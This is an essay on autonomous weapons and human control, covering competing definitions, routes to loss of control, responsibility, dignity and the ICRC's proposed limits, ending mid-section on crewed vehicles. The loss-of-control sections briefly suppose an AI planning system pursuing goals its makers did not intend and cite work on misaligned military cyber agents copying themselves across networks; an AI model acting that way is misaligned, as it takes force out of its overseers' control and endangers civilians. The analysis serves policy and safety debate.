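# Keeping Autonomous Weapons Under Human Control: The Means and the Debate over Lethal Autonomy

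## What autonomous weapons are and how control over them can be lost

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further action by an operator (the person who launches, supervises or directs it). Such weapons are older than the debate about them, and many contain no artificial intelligence (AI). Warships have for decades carried guns that automatically track and shoot down incoming missiles, and armies laid mines long before that. Recent software can identify many more kinds of target, and armed forces now want to use it in many more places.

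Autonomous weapons all carry out a strike in much the same way. *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*, by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which acts as guardian of the law of war, describes the process. A person activates the weapon without knowing exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. Sensors measure the surroundings, software compares the readings with a target profile (the set of sensor readings that the weapon treats as a target), and a match triggers the strike. The profile might be the outline of a military vehicle or the movement of a human body. The last human decision therefore comes before anyone knows the particular victim, and most of the argument about these weapons concerns what can go wrong between that decision and the strike.

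The worst outcome is loss of control, when no responsible person can direct, limit or stop what the weapon does. A less serious outcome is a single unintended engagement, the usual term for an attack on people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. A crew that sees one and shuts the weapon down still has control.

### Autonomy belongs to functions

It is usually more useful to ask which of a weapon's functions are autonomous than whether the whole machine is. A weapon has to get to the right place, find possible targets, select one and attack it, and either a person or a machine can do each of these jobs. The ICRC calls acquiring, tracking, selecting and attacking targets the "critical functions". *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, repeats this list. Movement is not on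 it. An aircraft that flies itself to a war zone and then waits for someone on the ground to choose the target is highly automated but has little relevance to this debate.

The ICRC calls mines rudimentary autonomous weapons. They are rudimentary because they neither move nor search for targets. A mine may have only one sensor, such as a plate that registers weight, and its target profile is then anything heavy enough to trigger it. Mines are still autonomous because every critical step happens without a person.

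A ship's defensive gun such as the US Navy's Phalanx uses radar to search the sky and track what it finds, and it fires at objects whose speed and course resemble those of an attacking missile. The crew decides where the ship goes and when the gun is on.

The Israeli Harpy is a loitering munition, a small expendable aircraft that circles over an area and dives on its target. It targets transmitting radars. The person who launches it chooses the area and the time, and the munition finds the radar. In 2014, UNIDIR listed it among the few deployed weapons that are mobile and operate without human approval of specific targets.

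Some drones carry image-recognition software, which is trained on pictures to find objects in the camera's view. Soldiers can use such a drone in two ways. An operator may mark a truck on the screen and let the software keep the drone on it for the last stretch of flight, when jamming often cuts the radio link. Or the operator may send the drone to an area and let the software select a target. The airframe and camera are the same in both cases, and perhaps only a setting differs. The Russian drone that killed three people near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia on July 6, 2026 seems to have been used in the second way. The evidence for this includes The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and the object-recognition software that investigators found in the wreckage, which Katola reported in *A Russian drone chose its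 own target and killed three* (2026).

### Approval, supervision, or neither

People in the field often classify weapons by the operator's role. With human approval ("in the loop"), software may find and propose a target, but the weapon doesn't fire until someone agrees. With human supervision ("on the loop"), the weapon acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With neither ("out of the loop"), the weapon completes its task whether or not anyone is watching. Phalanx normally operates under supervision. A mine operates without approval or supervision, as does a Harpy once it is out of contact. The drone can fall into any of these categories, depending on its settings and whether the radio link survives.

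A UN panel of experts described weapons of the last sort in Libya in March 2020. *ICRC calls for new legal rules on autonomous weapons*, by Article 36, a British group that campaigns for controls on weapons, quotes the panel's statement that Kargu-2 munitions could attack without a data link to their operator. The statement describes a capability but doesn't establish which strikes, if any, relied on it.

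The line between supervised and unsupervised weapons is not sharp. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry on the subject, gives the example of a sentry gun that fires at anything moving inside a set area but that its commander can switch off. The entry classes the gun, like Phalanx, as out of the loop because humans monitor and react so poorly compared with the machine, and it treats the difference as one of degree. That seems right, and it means we can conclude very little from an off switch without knowing how many seconds the operator has to use it.

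### Three definitions and what they cover

Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) but still do not share a definition of them. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes the same lack of agreement as a gap in the American effort to put AI into weapons.

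The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), also known as Directive 3000.09, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can choose and attack targets by itself after activation, with no more input from an operator. This includes weapons that an operator supervises. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks is a specific target group, but a model of tank is not. A munition sent after "that radar" is therefore semi-autonomous, while one sent after "any radar of this type over there" is autonomous. For some homing munitions, the classification depends not only on the hardware but also on crew procedures that make it likely that only the chosen target will be in view when the seeker switches on.

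The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly centres its definition on weapons that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. The definition does not require AI, and it includes mines, ships' close-in guns and certain loitering munitions. It excludes weapons that are autonomous only in navigation or in "locking on" to a target that someone has already defined. The ICRC also leaves aside software that only advises the people who choose targets.

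China took a very different line in a paper it submitted to the CCW talks in April 2018. As quoted in *China's position on autonomous weapons*, the paper gave lethal autonomous weapons five essential features:

1. Lethality: the weapon carries enough explosive or other payload to kill.
2. Autonomy: no human intervenes or controls it during the entire task.
3. Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it after activation.
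4. Indiscriminate effects: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios or targets.
5. Evolution: it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond human expectations.

Applied to the four example weapons, the definitions come out like this.

| Weapon | US Department of Defense | ICRC | China's 2018 criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine | No; the directive excludes mines | Yes | No; it does not learn |
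| Ship's defensive gun | Yes, as a supervised weapon | Yes | No; the crew can stop it |
| Radar-seeking loitering munition | Yes, when sent after a type of radar | Yes | No; it attacks only radars and does not learn |
| Drone with image recognition | Only if the software picks the target | Only if the software picks the target | No, as long as its software stays fixed in flight |

The mine comes closest to China's description. A simple mine is lethal, operates without human involvement, cannot be switched off and cannot tell a soldier from a farmer. It does not fit the description because it does not learn.

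A weapon must have all five features to meet the definition, so a maker can take a weapon outside it by removing any one of them, for example by freezing the software or adding an off switch, even one that nobody would have time to press. A ban on these terms would require its signatories to give up almost nothing. Few generals would want a weapon with all five features, and weapons with the fourth are already unlawful, since customary law prohibits weapons that cannot be directed at a specific military target.

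The People's Republic of China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) makes the serious counterargument that autonomy at some steps of an attack need not make the attack indiscriminate, and that a general prohibition could take away legitimate means of defence. Phalanx is a good example of what Chinese officials might mean. The paper also puts the five features to a new use, as marks of "unacceptable" weapons, and adds an "acceptable" class that humans can suspend at any time. This is an improvement, but some weapons fit neither class. A Harpy that nobody can recall is not unacceptable, because it lacks the five features, but it is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

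Politics probably shaped the wording. China had supported a legally binding protocol in 2016, but the 2018 paper dropped that support, as the American security law site Lawfare noted. Days later, the Chinese delegation called for a ban, but only on the weapons' use. On the same day, the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms. *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents the two announcements together as an example of this ambiguity.

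A wide definition also covers weapons that hardly anyone wants to abolish. The ICRC's, for example, includes guns that protect sailors from missiles. That definition can therefore only be a first step, and someone must then decide which of the weapons it covers to prohibit and which to restrict.

### Four routes to loss of control

The risk grows with how much can change between the last informed human decision and the strike. A rifle bullet cannot be recalled, but little can change in the second or so before it hits. Control can be lost in four ways, and a remedy for one may not help with the others.

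The most obvious way users can lose control of an autonomous weapon is that it behaves in a way they did not expect. Malfunction is only one cause. The US Department of Defense's list of causes of "failure" includes coding errors and broken communications, but also decoys, jamming, human error and unanticipated situations. In an example from the ICRC's paper, a weapon meant to strike utility trucks that soldiers have taken over may be set off by similar trucks full of fleeing civilians. The readings match the target profile, but the profile was a poor stand-in for what the commander wanted. UNIDIR adds that a weapon predictable over the open sea may not be predictable in a city, and that a predictable action can still have a surprising result. In swarms, behaviour also emerges from the interaction of many machines, and a commander can anticipate it only as a range of probabilities. Unexpected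 behaviour becomes a loss of control when users have no effective way to stop the weapon.

Control can also be lost when the weapon works as designed but the human role becomes nominal. Article 36 (2015) insisted that control must be more than a person pressing a button when a computer instructs them to. Operators are more likely to slip into that role when they have only a few seconds for each decision, or through automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking. Under the American definition, a weapon stays semi-autonomous as long as an operator selects the targets, however little thought goes into selecting them, and the ICRC's definition leaves out advisory software. An army could therefore lose control in this way without owning any weapon that counts as autonomous. The loss would also be hard to notice from the records, because operators might approve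 nearly every suggestion either without checking or because the suggestions are very good.

Weapons and the ways they are used can also change after approval. Engineers update the software, commanders add a type of target, or a unit takes a weapon built for the desert into a town. UNIDIR notes that armed forces have always used weapons in ways their designers did not plan. American policy calls for new senior approval when the algorithms, targets or surroundings differ "substantially" from those already approved, but this leaves open how to handle a series of small updates, none of them substantial on its own. In the extreme case, a weapon keeps learning during use, and its functioning can drift away from what the reviewers examined without anyone deciding to change it. The ICRC holds that any such change requires a new legal review if it affects how the weapon selects or attacks targets.

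Control can also be lost when a weapon obeys the wrong party. An enemy may break into its software, tamper with parts before delivery, or feed its sensors false signals, which steers the weapon without taking command of it. The risk is greater in war than peacetime testing suggests, because the enemy is trying hard to make the weapon fail. The wrong party might also be an AI system that an army uses to plan attacks or direct other weapons. If that system pursues a goal its makers did not intend, each weapon under it may work perfectly and receive what look like ordinary orders. Hacking and jamming are routine in war, but the case for this last possibility rests mainly on arguments about how advanced AI might behave, which come from a separate body of writing.

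### Meaningful human control and loss of control

Arms-control writers usually speak of "meaningful human control", a phrase from Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), which was a reply to British policy. Ministers had assured Parliament that weapons would always be under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described a drone that searches an area and reports to a supervisor, and called it "only a small technical step" from there to a drone that fires based on its own sensor data. According to the note, this could be entirely legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

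Article 36 saw that the ministers' promise ruled out nothing, since a human always sets some limits on a mission. The group therefore asked for "meaningful" human control over each individual attack. It named three requirements, while allowing that there might be more. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, the reason for proposing a target and the likely effects. A person must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for what follows.

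Other users of the phrase soon dropped the words "over individual attacks", and UNIDIR observed a year later that people variously applied it to weapon systems, critical functions or single attacks. Some argued that reliable design is itself a form of human control, so no person is needed for each decision. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment", leaves room for that view. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre pointed out that many existing and uncontroversial weapons would fail one proposed set of minimum standards. On the phrase's vagueness, UNIDIR replied that the law of war already uses undefined terms such as "unnecessary suffering". That is true, though courts and armies have had much longer to debate what that term means.

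AI-safety writers usually use "loss of control" to mean that human oversight fails to constrain a capable, general-purpose AI system. In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) criticize this literature for seldom explaining what control is. They define it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They argue that it requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, as well as subordinate parts whose goals fit the overall goal. In their account, control comes in degrees and always belongs to someone in particular, and people can lose some of it to systems far below superhuman ability.

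The two lists partly overlap, but each leaves out something the other includes. Article 36's "information" is roughly Chin and colleagues' sensing, and a commander who has a working stop button but doesn't know what the weapon is approaching has lost that part of the loop. Accountability is central for the arms-control writers but has no real counterpart among Chin and colleagues' conditions for being in control. Article 36's three requirements, in turn, don't cover a machine whose goals have gone astray or stopping a weapon after launch.

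Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, criticise how both military ethicists and AI-safety writers treat loss of control. They argue that military ethicists have placed too little emphasis on it, concentrating instead on physical weapons, dehumanisation and who is responsible when a machine kills. They say AI-safety writers discuss it only vaguely, without showing how a misaligned system would get from a bad goal to large-scale damage. The criticism of ethicists fits the academic work Dubber and Lazar cite better than it fits official rules, since the 2023 American directive already has provisions on tampering, outside interference and deactivating systems that misbehave.

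Dubber and Lazar worry less about runaway physical weapons than about software agents that can copy themselves across networks. A physical weapon needs fuel, ammunition and maintenance, so they consider a single rogue platform "more like an industrial accident" than a catastrophe. They are surely right about one drone, but their argument is weaker for a thousand drones running the same software. One error or one intruder may affect all of them at once, and a few minutes of fuel is enough to kill many people.

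### What the law asks of the people in charge

International humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, sets the minimum that control must achieve. It has no rule specific to autonomous weapons, but it imposes three duties on anyone who plans or carries out an attack with any weapon.

Distinction means attacking only fighters and military objects, never civilians or civilian objects. It also protects fighters who are surrendering or too badly wounded to defend themselves. Proportionality means not launching an attack whose expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with its expected concrete military advantage. Precaution means taking every practicable step to spare civilians: checking the target, choosing the less harmful weapon, giving a warning where circumstances permit, and calling off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

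Each duty depends on facts that can change quickly. A lorry is a lawful target while it carries troops to the front and may be a civilian vehicle an hour later. A soldier raising his arms to surrender and one shouldering a rifle can look alike to a sensor. More time passes between the judgment and the strike with an autonomous weapon than when an operator picks a target and fires at once, and the ICRC concludes that the commander must judge in advance every strike the weapon might make, throughout the area and for the whole time it is active. A competent officer can probably do that for a weapon used against missiles over an empty stretch of sea for ten minutes, but nobody could do it for one used in a city for several hours.

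## Deciding which uses of autonomous force to rule out

Some uses of autonomous weapons are already unlawful, since no commander could judge in advance every strike a weapon might make in a crowded city. Governments still have to decide whether to leave that judgment to each commander or settle some cases beforehand. They can prohibit a type of weapon, restrict its use, or permit it under the existing law of war. They can also treat different weapons differently. For instance, a proposed American ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons would not affect a ship's defensive guns.

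*Defending the Boundary* (Brehm, 2017) described three camps in the UN talks. Campaigners and some governments wanted a preventive ban, a second group preferred softer measures such as guidance on legal reviews, and a third thought existing law was enough. The camps disagree both about how well machines will perform and about whether even a machine that performs well should kill people.

### Who answers for the deaths

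The "responsibility gap" began as a problem about civilian machines. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally passes control to the operator through the manual, which describes what the machine will do. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. This arrangement fails for machines that keep learning after delivery. In one of Matthias's examples, a lift adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive stranded on the 34th floor for half an hour. Nobody instructed it to do that and the manufacturer could not have predicted it, so we cannot fairly blame anyone. Matthias thought it unrealistic to give such machines up, and concluded that society would have to face the gap.

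For war, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, chose the option that Matthias had dismissed. Sparrow imagined an aircraft under AI control that deliberately bombs soldiers who are surrendering, and asked whom we should try for the war crime. In outline, the argument runs:

1. It is wrong to fight with a weapon if, as a rule, we cannot justly hold anyone responsible for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible, because a system that learns and chooses will do things they could neither predict nor control.
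3. The commander is not responsible, because orders influence such a system without determining what it does.
4. The machine is not responsible, because nobody can punish a thing that cannot suffer.
5. So it is wrong to use such weapons in war.

The first premise rests on respect for the enemy. Sparrow holds that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that an army that cannot tell the relatives this has treated its enemies like vermin.

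Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, give the best reply, which builds on Sparrow's own analogy. Sparrow compared the machines to child soldiers, who are independent enough to escape their commanders' control but too immature to blame. Simpson and Müller point out that when children kill for the Lord's Resistance Army, which abducted and armed them in Uganda and neighbouring countries, responsibility clearly lies with its leader, Joseph Kony, and his adult lieutenants. Giving a dangerous job to someone who is only nearly competent is negligent, as it would be to hand a learner driver the keys and stay at home. Generals and politicians who field a nearly competent weapon are negligent in the same way.

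Simpson and Müller do concede a smaller gap, in which nobody is to blame for a harm. Engineers build a bridge to a "tolerance level", a required standard of reliability that covers things like the loads and earthquakes it must withstand. If a seven-ton lorry brings down a bridge marked for five tons, the driver is to blame. If the bridge falls in a flood of the sort expected once in 300 years, perhaps nobody is. Regulators can judge whether a drug meets its tolerance level only across many patients. If the level allows hallucinations in one patient in a thousand, a single case doesn't show that the drug has failed to meet it, though the company still has to answer for the harm. On this view, an autonomous weapon should be judged mainly by whether it spreads risk fairly, and Simpson and Müller think some would. Civilians in the target area may be harder to convince, since they don't choose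 the tolerance level and, unlike patients, may get nothing in return for the risk.

Criminal law has a similar gap. A commander is liable for a subordinate's crime only if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to act. In a 2013 report to the UN Human Rights Council, Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, asked whether commanders would understand the software well enough to be liable on that basis. Victims would also find it hard to sue the manufacturer, because they would have to do so in a foreign country and often lack the money. Heyns suggested that armies could address the problem by naming the responsible person before each use, recording every lethal strike and reviewing all the footage.

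Those remedies would close most of the gap for a weapon whose behaviour people can predict. Sparrow accepts that existing weapons are like long-range artillery, in that the officer who orders fire takes responsibility for shells that land in the wrong place. The argument therefore has little force against a radar-seeking munition with fixed software, but it is a serious objection to a weapon that keeps learning after launch.

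### Whether a machine may take a life

Some critics would object to an autonomous strike even if it were lawful and everyone knew who launched the weapon. They hold that taking a life is legitimate only if a person has considered whether to take it. An autonomous weapon kills people whom nobody has considered, so these critics conclude that using one against people is wrong, however few mistakes it makes.

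Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, states the first premise as a duty never to delegate the decision to kill, and compares it to the right to due process. A court can automate its paperwork, but a defendant is entitled to have a human weigh the evidence and consider whether the rule fits the case. Like Article 36, Asaro wants more than a person pressing a button, and adds that whoever decides needs time and training as well as information. Heyns, who likens machines that kill people to "mechanized pesticide", adds that soldiers can show a mercy that no rule requires, and that people who order killing should have to feel the loss it causes.

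Ordinary war already falls well short of the standard this argument sets. Gunners shell positions they cannot see, and a bomber crew does not consider each soldier in a barracks. The law of war allows armies to attack enemy fighters as a category. If dignity rules out autonomous weapons, it seems to rule out artillery too. Sharkey (2018), in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, names Birnbacher and Pop among the critics of the appeal to dignity.

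Defenders of the dignity objection can answer that the gunner's commander chose that position on that day for a reason someone could later give to the families. For an autonomous strike, the only reason might be that the dead matched a profile. *Crimes of Dispassion* also extends the worry to the people who use the weapons, arguing that their moral restraint weakens as killing becomes routine. These differences are real, though they are differences of degree. The objection is hardest to defend when a machine would kill fewer civilians than soldiers would. Anyone who would still forbid the machine on grounds of dignity has to accept some civilian deaths that using it might have avoided.

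Purves, Jenkins and Strawser make the related argument that nobody can reduce moral reasoning to code and that a machine cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* (2017) rejects both their argument and Sparrow's. A companion essay on the Oxford Uehiro Centre's site, *What the present debate about autonomous weapons is getting wrong* (2017), concludes that there are "no killer robots, just us." That seems right about today's machines, since people choose their target profiles, but it doesn't settle whether those people chose with enough care.

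### Law that depends on context

Whether an attack on a person is lawful often depends on what that person is doing and why. An autonomous weapon relies on a general target profile, which does not capture intentions, so it cannot be relied on to attack people only when the law allows it.

The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The law still protects him if he wants to sell them, but if he is taking them to the enemy, he is a lawful target for as long as the theft lasts. A camera would record the same thing in both cases. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since France and Belgium regard it as a sign of surrender while the United States and Canada regard it as a request to talk. A wounded soldier crawling towards enemy lines may be looking for a doctor. The ICRC warns that an army that sent out a large swarm unable to recognise such people might in effect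 be fighting on the basis that there would be no survivors, which is a war crime in itself.

Asaro makes the same point with the Red Cross guidance on when a civilian has joined the fighting. The civilian's act must be likely to cause enough harm, must cause it directly, and must be meant to help one side against the other. Each test requires understanding tactics and motives.

Defenders of autonomous weapons usually reply that soldiers are also bad at telling fighters from civilians, and that the machines should be compared with the people they would replace. Heyns, though a critic, accepted much of this argument. A frightened soldier who cannot tell whether a stranger is armed may shoot at once, while a robot could move closer and fire only if fired upon. He thought that a machine that only returned fire on a traditional battlefield might well comply with the law, but that one looking for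 fighters in plain clothes might not.

Progress in AI has also weakened the argument. Asaro wrote in 2012 that no known algorithm could draw insight from conflicting interpretations of a legal case. Large language models now do this, with mixed reliability. It is much less clear whether the computer in a small munition could do it in a second while an enemy tries to fool it.

The ICRC holds that the user must judge every strike in advance. This version of the argument depends less on what machines can do, but it still depends partly on their performance. If a weapon recognised surrender as dependably as a good fuse works, a commander could reasonably count on it. The ICRC claims that no general target profile is likely to be that good, which is a prediction, though a reasonable one for now.

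### Making force easier to use

Leaders hesitate to go to war partly because their own soldiers may die. Autonomous weapons would keep many of those soldiers out of danger, so leaders would hesitate less and there would be more wars.

More frequent conflict could outweigh any gain in precision. Ten conflicts that each kill 1,000 people kill 10,000 in total. If autonomous weapons halve the deaths per conflict but make force so easy to use that there are 21 conflicts, the total rises to 10,500. In general, a weapon that cuts deaths per conflict by some factor saves lives overall only if the number of conflicts grows by less than that factor. Nobody knows how large either factor would be. Heyns makes the same argument without numbers, and adds that presenting unmanned weapons as a cheaper alternative to a ground invasion is often misleading. If the public would not have supported an invasion,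 the real alternative was not to use force.

The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman reply that this argument would also rule out smart bombs and high-altitude bombing, which reduce the attacker's risk too. Heyns answers that eliminating the risk is different from lowering it, because a war in which only one side can die is closer to plain killing. Even so, most of that change came with remote control, since a pilot on another continent is already safe. Autonomy mainly adds scale, because an army no longer needs an operator for each drone or a working link to it.

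Two related worries have more to do with autonomy itself. Machines may start or escalate a fight that no leader wanted. Asaro compares this to the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when automated trading systems accelerated a fall of about 1,000 points, or 9%, in the Dow Jones share index. Rulers might also turn the weapons on their own people, and Heyns notes that machines do not question their commanders. The law is stricter on force used outside the fighting of a war. Brehm concludes that human rights law then requires a person to be actively engaged in every use of force, which leaves very little room for autonomous weapons in policing.

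### Arkin's case for machines over soldiers

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has made the best-known moral case for lethal autonomy. He argues that soldiers break the law of war largely because they are afraid for their lives, angry or frustrated, while a machine has no such emotions and need not protect itself. If engineers can also build the law into it, he concludes, it will obey the law better than soldiers do, and using it will save innocent lives. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2020), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Meaningful Human Control*, trace the idea to a talk Arkin gave at a robotics symposium in Sanremo in 2004.

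Arkin proposed an "ethical governor" that would block any action forbidden by the law of war, the rules of engagement or the commander's orders. Programmers would translate these into constraints, and the governor would check each intended action against them. Supporters add that machines keep records and don't conceal a comrade's wrongdoing. *Warfare* cites research in which up to 45% of soldiers and 60% of Marines would not report a comrade who injured or killed an innocent person.

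The premise about soldiers is hard to dispute. The weak point is the governor, which can block an attack on a surrendering soldier only after something has recognised the surrender. According to Amoroso and Tamburrini, the roboticist Noel Sharkey argued that no foreseeable technology would apply the law better than people do, and that machines fighting other machines would behave unpredictably. Soldiers also commit some atrocities under orders, and a machine without fear or anger would carry out such orders very efficiently.

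Arkin's comparison also leaves out a third possibility, a drone controlled by a person at a safe distance. The operator has no need to shoot first in self-defence, and can let a suspicious stranger come closer while risking only the drone. An army could also equip the drone with an ethical governor, so that the software could veto an attack but never start one. This would fit Asaro's proposal to spend research money on helping people make better decisions. Arkin's thesis is a strong argument for such a veto, but it supports full autonomy only where nobody can control the weapon remotely, or where the human operator makes things worse.

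### Regulation instead of a ban

Anderson and Waxman make their main case in a 2013 essay subtitled "Why a Ban Won't Work and How the Laws of War Can". They argue that autonomy arrives in small steps, often from civilian products, so negotiators will struggle to define where prohibited autonomy begins. States that care least about the law will ignore a ban or cheat. A ban would also prevent the use of more precise machines that might save lives. In their view, states should therefore develop common standards and good practice under existing law. In a later article with Daniel Reisner, they called a ban "misguided", as Brehm records.

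Past weapons treaties offer some support to both sides. States restricted landmines in 1980 and again in 1996, and in 1997 most of them decided that restrictions had failed and banned anti-personnel mines. The ICRC credits that ban with a vast fall in the number of victims, but acknowledges that some military powers have refused to give up the mines before their rivals do. It considers the bans on certain exploding bullets in 1868 and on blinding lasers in 1995 more successful, because they came before anyone had fielded the weapons. Neither of these bans stopped armies from using explosives or lasers against equipment.

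Autonomy, however, will probably be harder to give up than blinding lasers were. And if investigators are right that software chose the target in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026, the chance to act before anyone uses the weapons is disappearing. The best answer to Anderson and Waxman is that negotiators can combine bans with regulation. If they cannot agree on which uses are acceptable in every case, they may still be able to agree on one or two clear prohibitions and regulate everything else.

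### Speed and jamming

The two remaining arguments for autonomy are military. One is that some attacks come too fast for people to respond. A missile that appears nine kilometres away, flying at 900 metres a second, will arrive in ten seconds, and a crew may face several at once during a large attack. If crews are allowed to defend themselves and cannot do it by hand, they may let a machine do it.

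Hardly anyone rejects this argument for guns that shoot at missiles. Amoroso and Tamburrini consider such systems hardly problematic because they perform a few fixed actions in predictable surroundings while people watch. But the argument covers only urgent defence and doesn't justify a weapon that searches for targets over several hours. Sparrow foresaw it spreading to air combat, where a pilot may have too little time to react, and where the first country to remove its pilots from the decision would push all the others to follow. In that case the need for speed comes partly from the race itself, and each side might be better off if both held back, though neither can safely do so alone.

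The other argument is that an enemy can jam the radio link on which a human operator depends, and a weapon that needs the operator's approval is then useless. Armies facing a capable enemy therefore need weapons that can operate without a link.

The risk of losing the link to the operator is a strong argument for some autonomy, but often not for letting the machine choose targets, since software can finish an attack on a target the operator has already marked. The army has to choose between losing the mission and letting software select a target only when the link fails before anyone has found one. Even then, military usefulness doesn't settle the matter, since poison gas was also useful and states still banned it. The ICRC adds that if another available weapon would let a person intervene or give civilians a warning, the duty of precaution may require the commander to use that one.

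### If the weapon were perfect

We can separate arguments about present technology from arguments that better technology cannot answer by imagining a weapon that never strikes anyone or anything the law protects. Such a weapon would need more than accuracy in the engineer's sense. A munition that always hits trucks of a certain shape is accurate, but it will still kill refugees who flee in such a truck.

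| Argument | What happens to it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Responsibility gap | Mostly fails | There are no unlawful deaths, and a commander who can foresee the results can answer for the lawful ones |
| Human dignity | Survives | The objection is to how people die, even when the killing is lawful |
| Law that depends on context | Mostly fails | The weapon gets the legal answer right; only Asaro's duty to deliberate remains |
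| Lower threshold for force | Survives and grows | Cleaner force is easier to choose |
| Arkin's thesis | Succeeds | The weapon never commits the crimes that soldiers commit |
| Regulation over a ban | Grows stronger | A ban would cost more lives, though cheating would be no easier or harder |
| Speed | Survives | People are still too slow |
| Jamming | Survives and grows | Losing contact no longer endangers civilians |

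Heyns regarded the dignity question as decisive because, if it is wrong in principle for machines to decide whom to kill, no level of performance can make it right. In practice, the two kinds of argument lead to different treaties, since someone who relies on the difficulty of recognising surrender should be willing to revisit a ban when machines improve, while someone who relies on dignity should not. It would help if governments told each other which kind of objection they have, because test results could change the minds only of those whose objection is about performance.

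The perfect weapon also shows how much Arkin's argument leans on performance. With a mediocre weapon, it becomes an argument for keeping the soldiers.

### The ICRC's two-part position

In 2021 the ICRC proposed a way to divide the subject. States should prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon and restrict all the others.

The first prohibition covers weapons whose effects people cannot "sufficiently" understand, predict and explain. The ICRC's 2026 paper derives this from existing law, on the grounds that a user who doesn't know what will set a weapon off cannot direct it at a military target. The ICRC mainly has in mind certain swarms and weapons that keep learning after activation. The responsibility gap is also widest for learning weapons.

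The scope of the rule depends on what "sufficiently" means, which states would have to specify. Most image recognition relies on neural networks, and Matthias pointed out that we can test what a network does but cannot look up what it has learned. On a strict reading, the rule would prohibit any weapon that uses such a network to choose targets. The ICRC leans toward this reading when it lists weapons with machine learning among the likely examples. On a looser reading, a network that stays fixed after testing might be allowed if its error rates in the relevant conditions were known and low.

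The second prohibition covers autonomous weapons designed or used to attack people. The ICRC gives an ethical reason, that a sensor and a program should not determine who dies, and a legal one, that a person's legal status can change within seconds. Because the prohibition rests on both, it would not automatically lapse if machines became better at recognising surrender.

Everything else would be legal under restrictions. Targets would have to be military "by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. This excludes a hotel where troops are sleeping or a bridge they are about to cross. Both can be lawful targets, but only because of their use or the enemy's plans, which can change after launch. States would also limit the area, duration and number of strikes, keep the weapons away from civilians, and ensure that a person can supervise them and switch them off. Where that is not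 feasible, the weapon would have to be able to destroy or disable itself. The ICRC argues that this roughly matches current practice, since armed forces mostly use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and ships, and nearly always with someone watching.

### Three cases

A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles easily meets the restrictions. Its behaviour is predictable, a missile is by nature a military target, and the crew can switch the gun off. The restrictions still matter because such guns may also engage aircraft, and a crew that left one on automatic beneath an airline route would break the rule against use near civilians.

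A loitering munition that attacks radars is a harder case. It does not target people, and its behaviour is reasonably predictable because it searches for a particular kind of signal. Neither prohibition therefore applies, and the result depends on the mission. The munition could comply with the ICRC's proposal if it were sent for twenty minutes over a desert where only the enemy operates radars. But Amoroso and Tamburrini note that the Harpy NG, a newer version of the Israeli munition, can patrol for several hours, during which civilians may enter the area. A radar next to a block of flats is still military by nature, but destroying it may kill the people who live there. The proposal would therefore rule out many uses of this weapon without banning it. An army that could not recall the munition would also need a reliable way to make it harmless at the end of the mission.

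The second prohibition rules out a drone that recognises people and attacks them by itself, however well it recognises them. It allows the same drone if an operator chooses each person, so compliance may depend on a software setting, which makes the prohibition easy to obey but also easy to break secretly. Makers may also try to evade it by claiming, for example, that a drone attacks rifles and that the people holding them are incidental. A treaty would need to treat an attack on a rifle someone is holding as an attack on a person.

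The prohibition carries a military risk. South Korea has placed guard robots that detect people by infrared in the demilitarised zone on its northern border. According to Heyns, humans operated them in 2013, but they also had an automatic mode. Few places have fewer civilians, so if autonomous fire at people were acceptable anywhere, it would be acceptable there. But a soldier who walks out of the north may be attacking or defecting, and the robot detects only his heat and movement. The ICRC's rule would forbid the automatic mode and require a guard to decide whether to fire, at the risk of responding too slowly to a mass attack.

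### People inside vehicles

An obvious objection to this line is that tanks have crews, so a weapon allowed to attack tanks by itself will kill people whom nobody chose as targets, just as one allowed to attack infantry would. The rule also seems perverse because it gives a soldier more protection on foot than in an armoured carrier, and armies could still kill people autonomously by targeting the vehicles they ride in.

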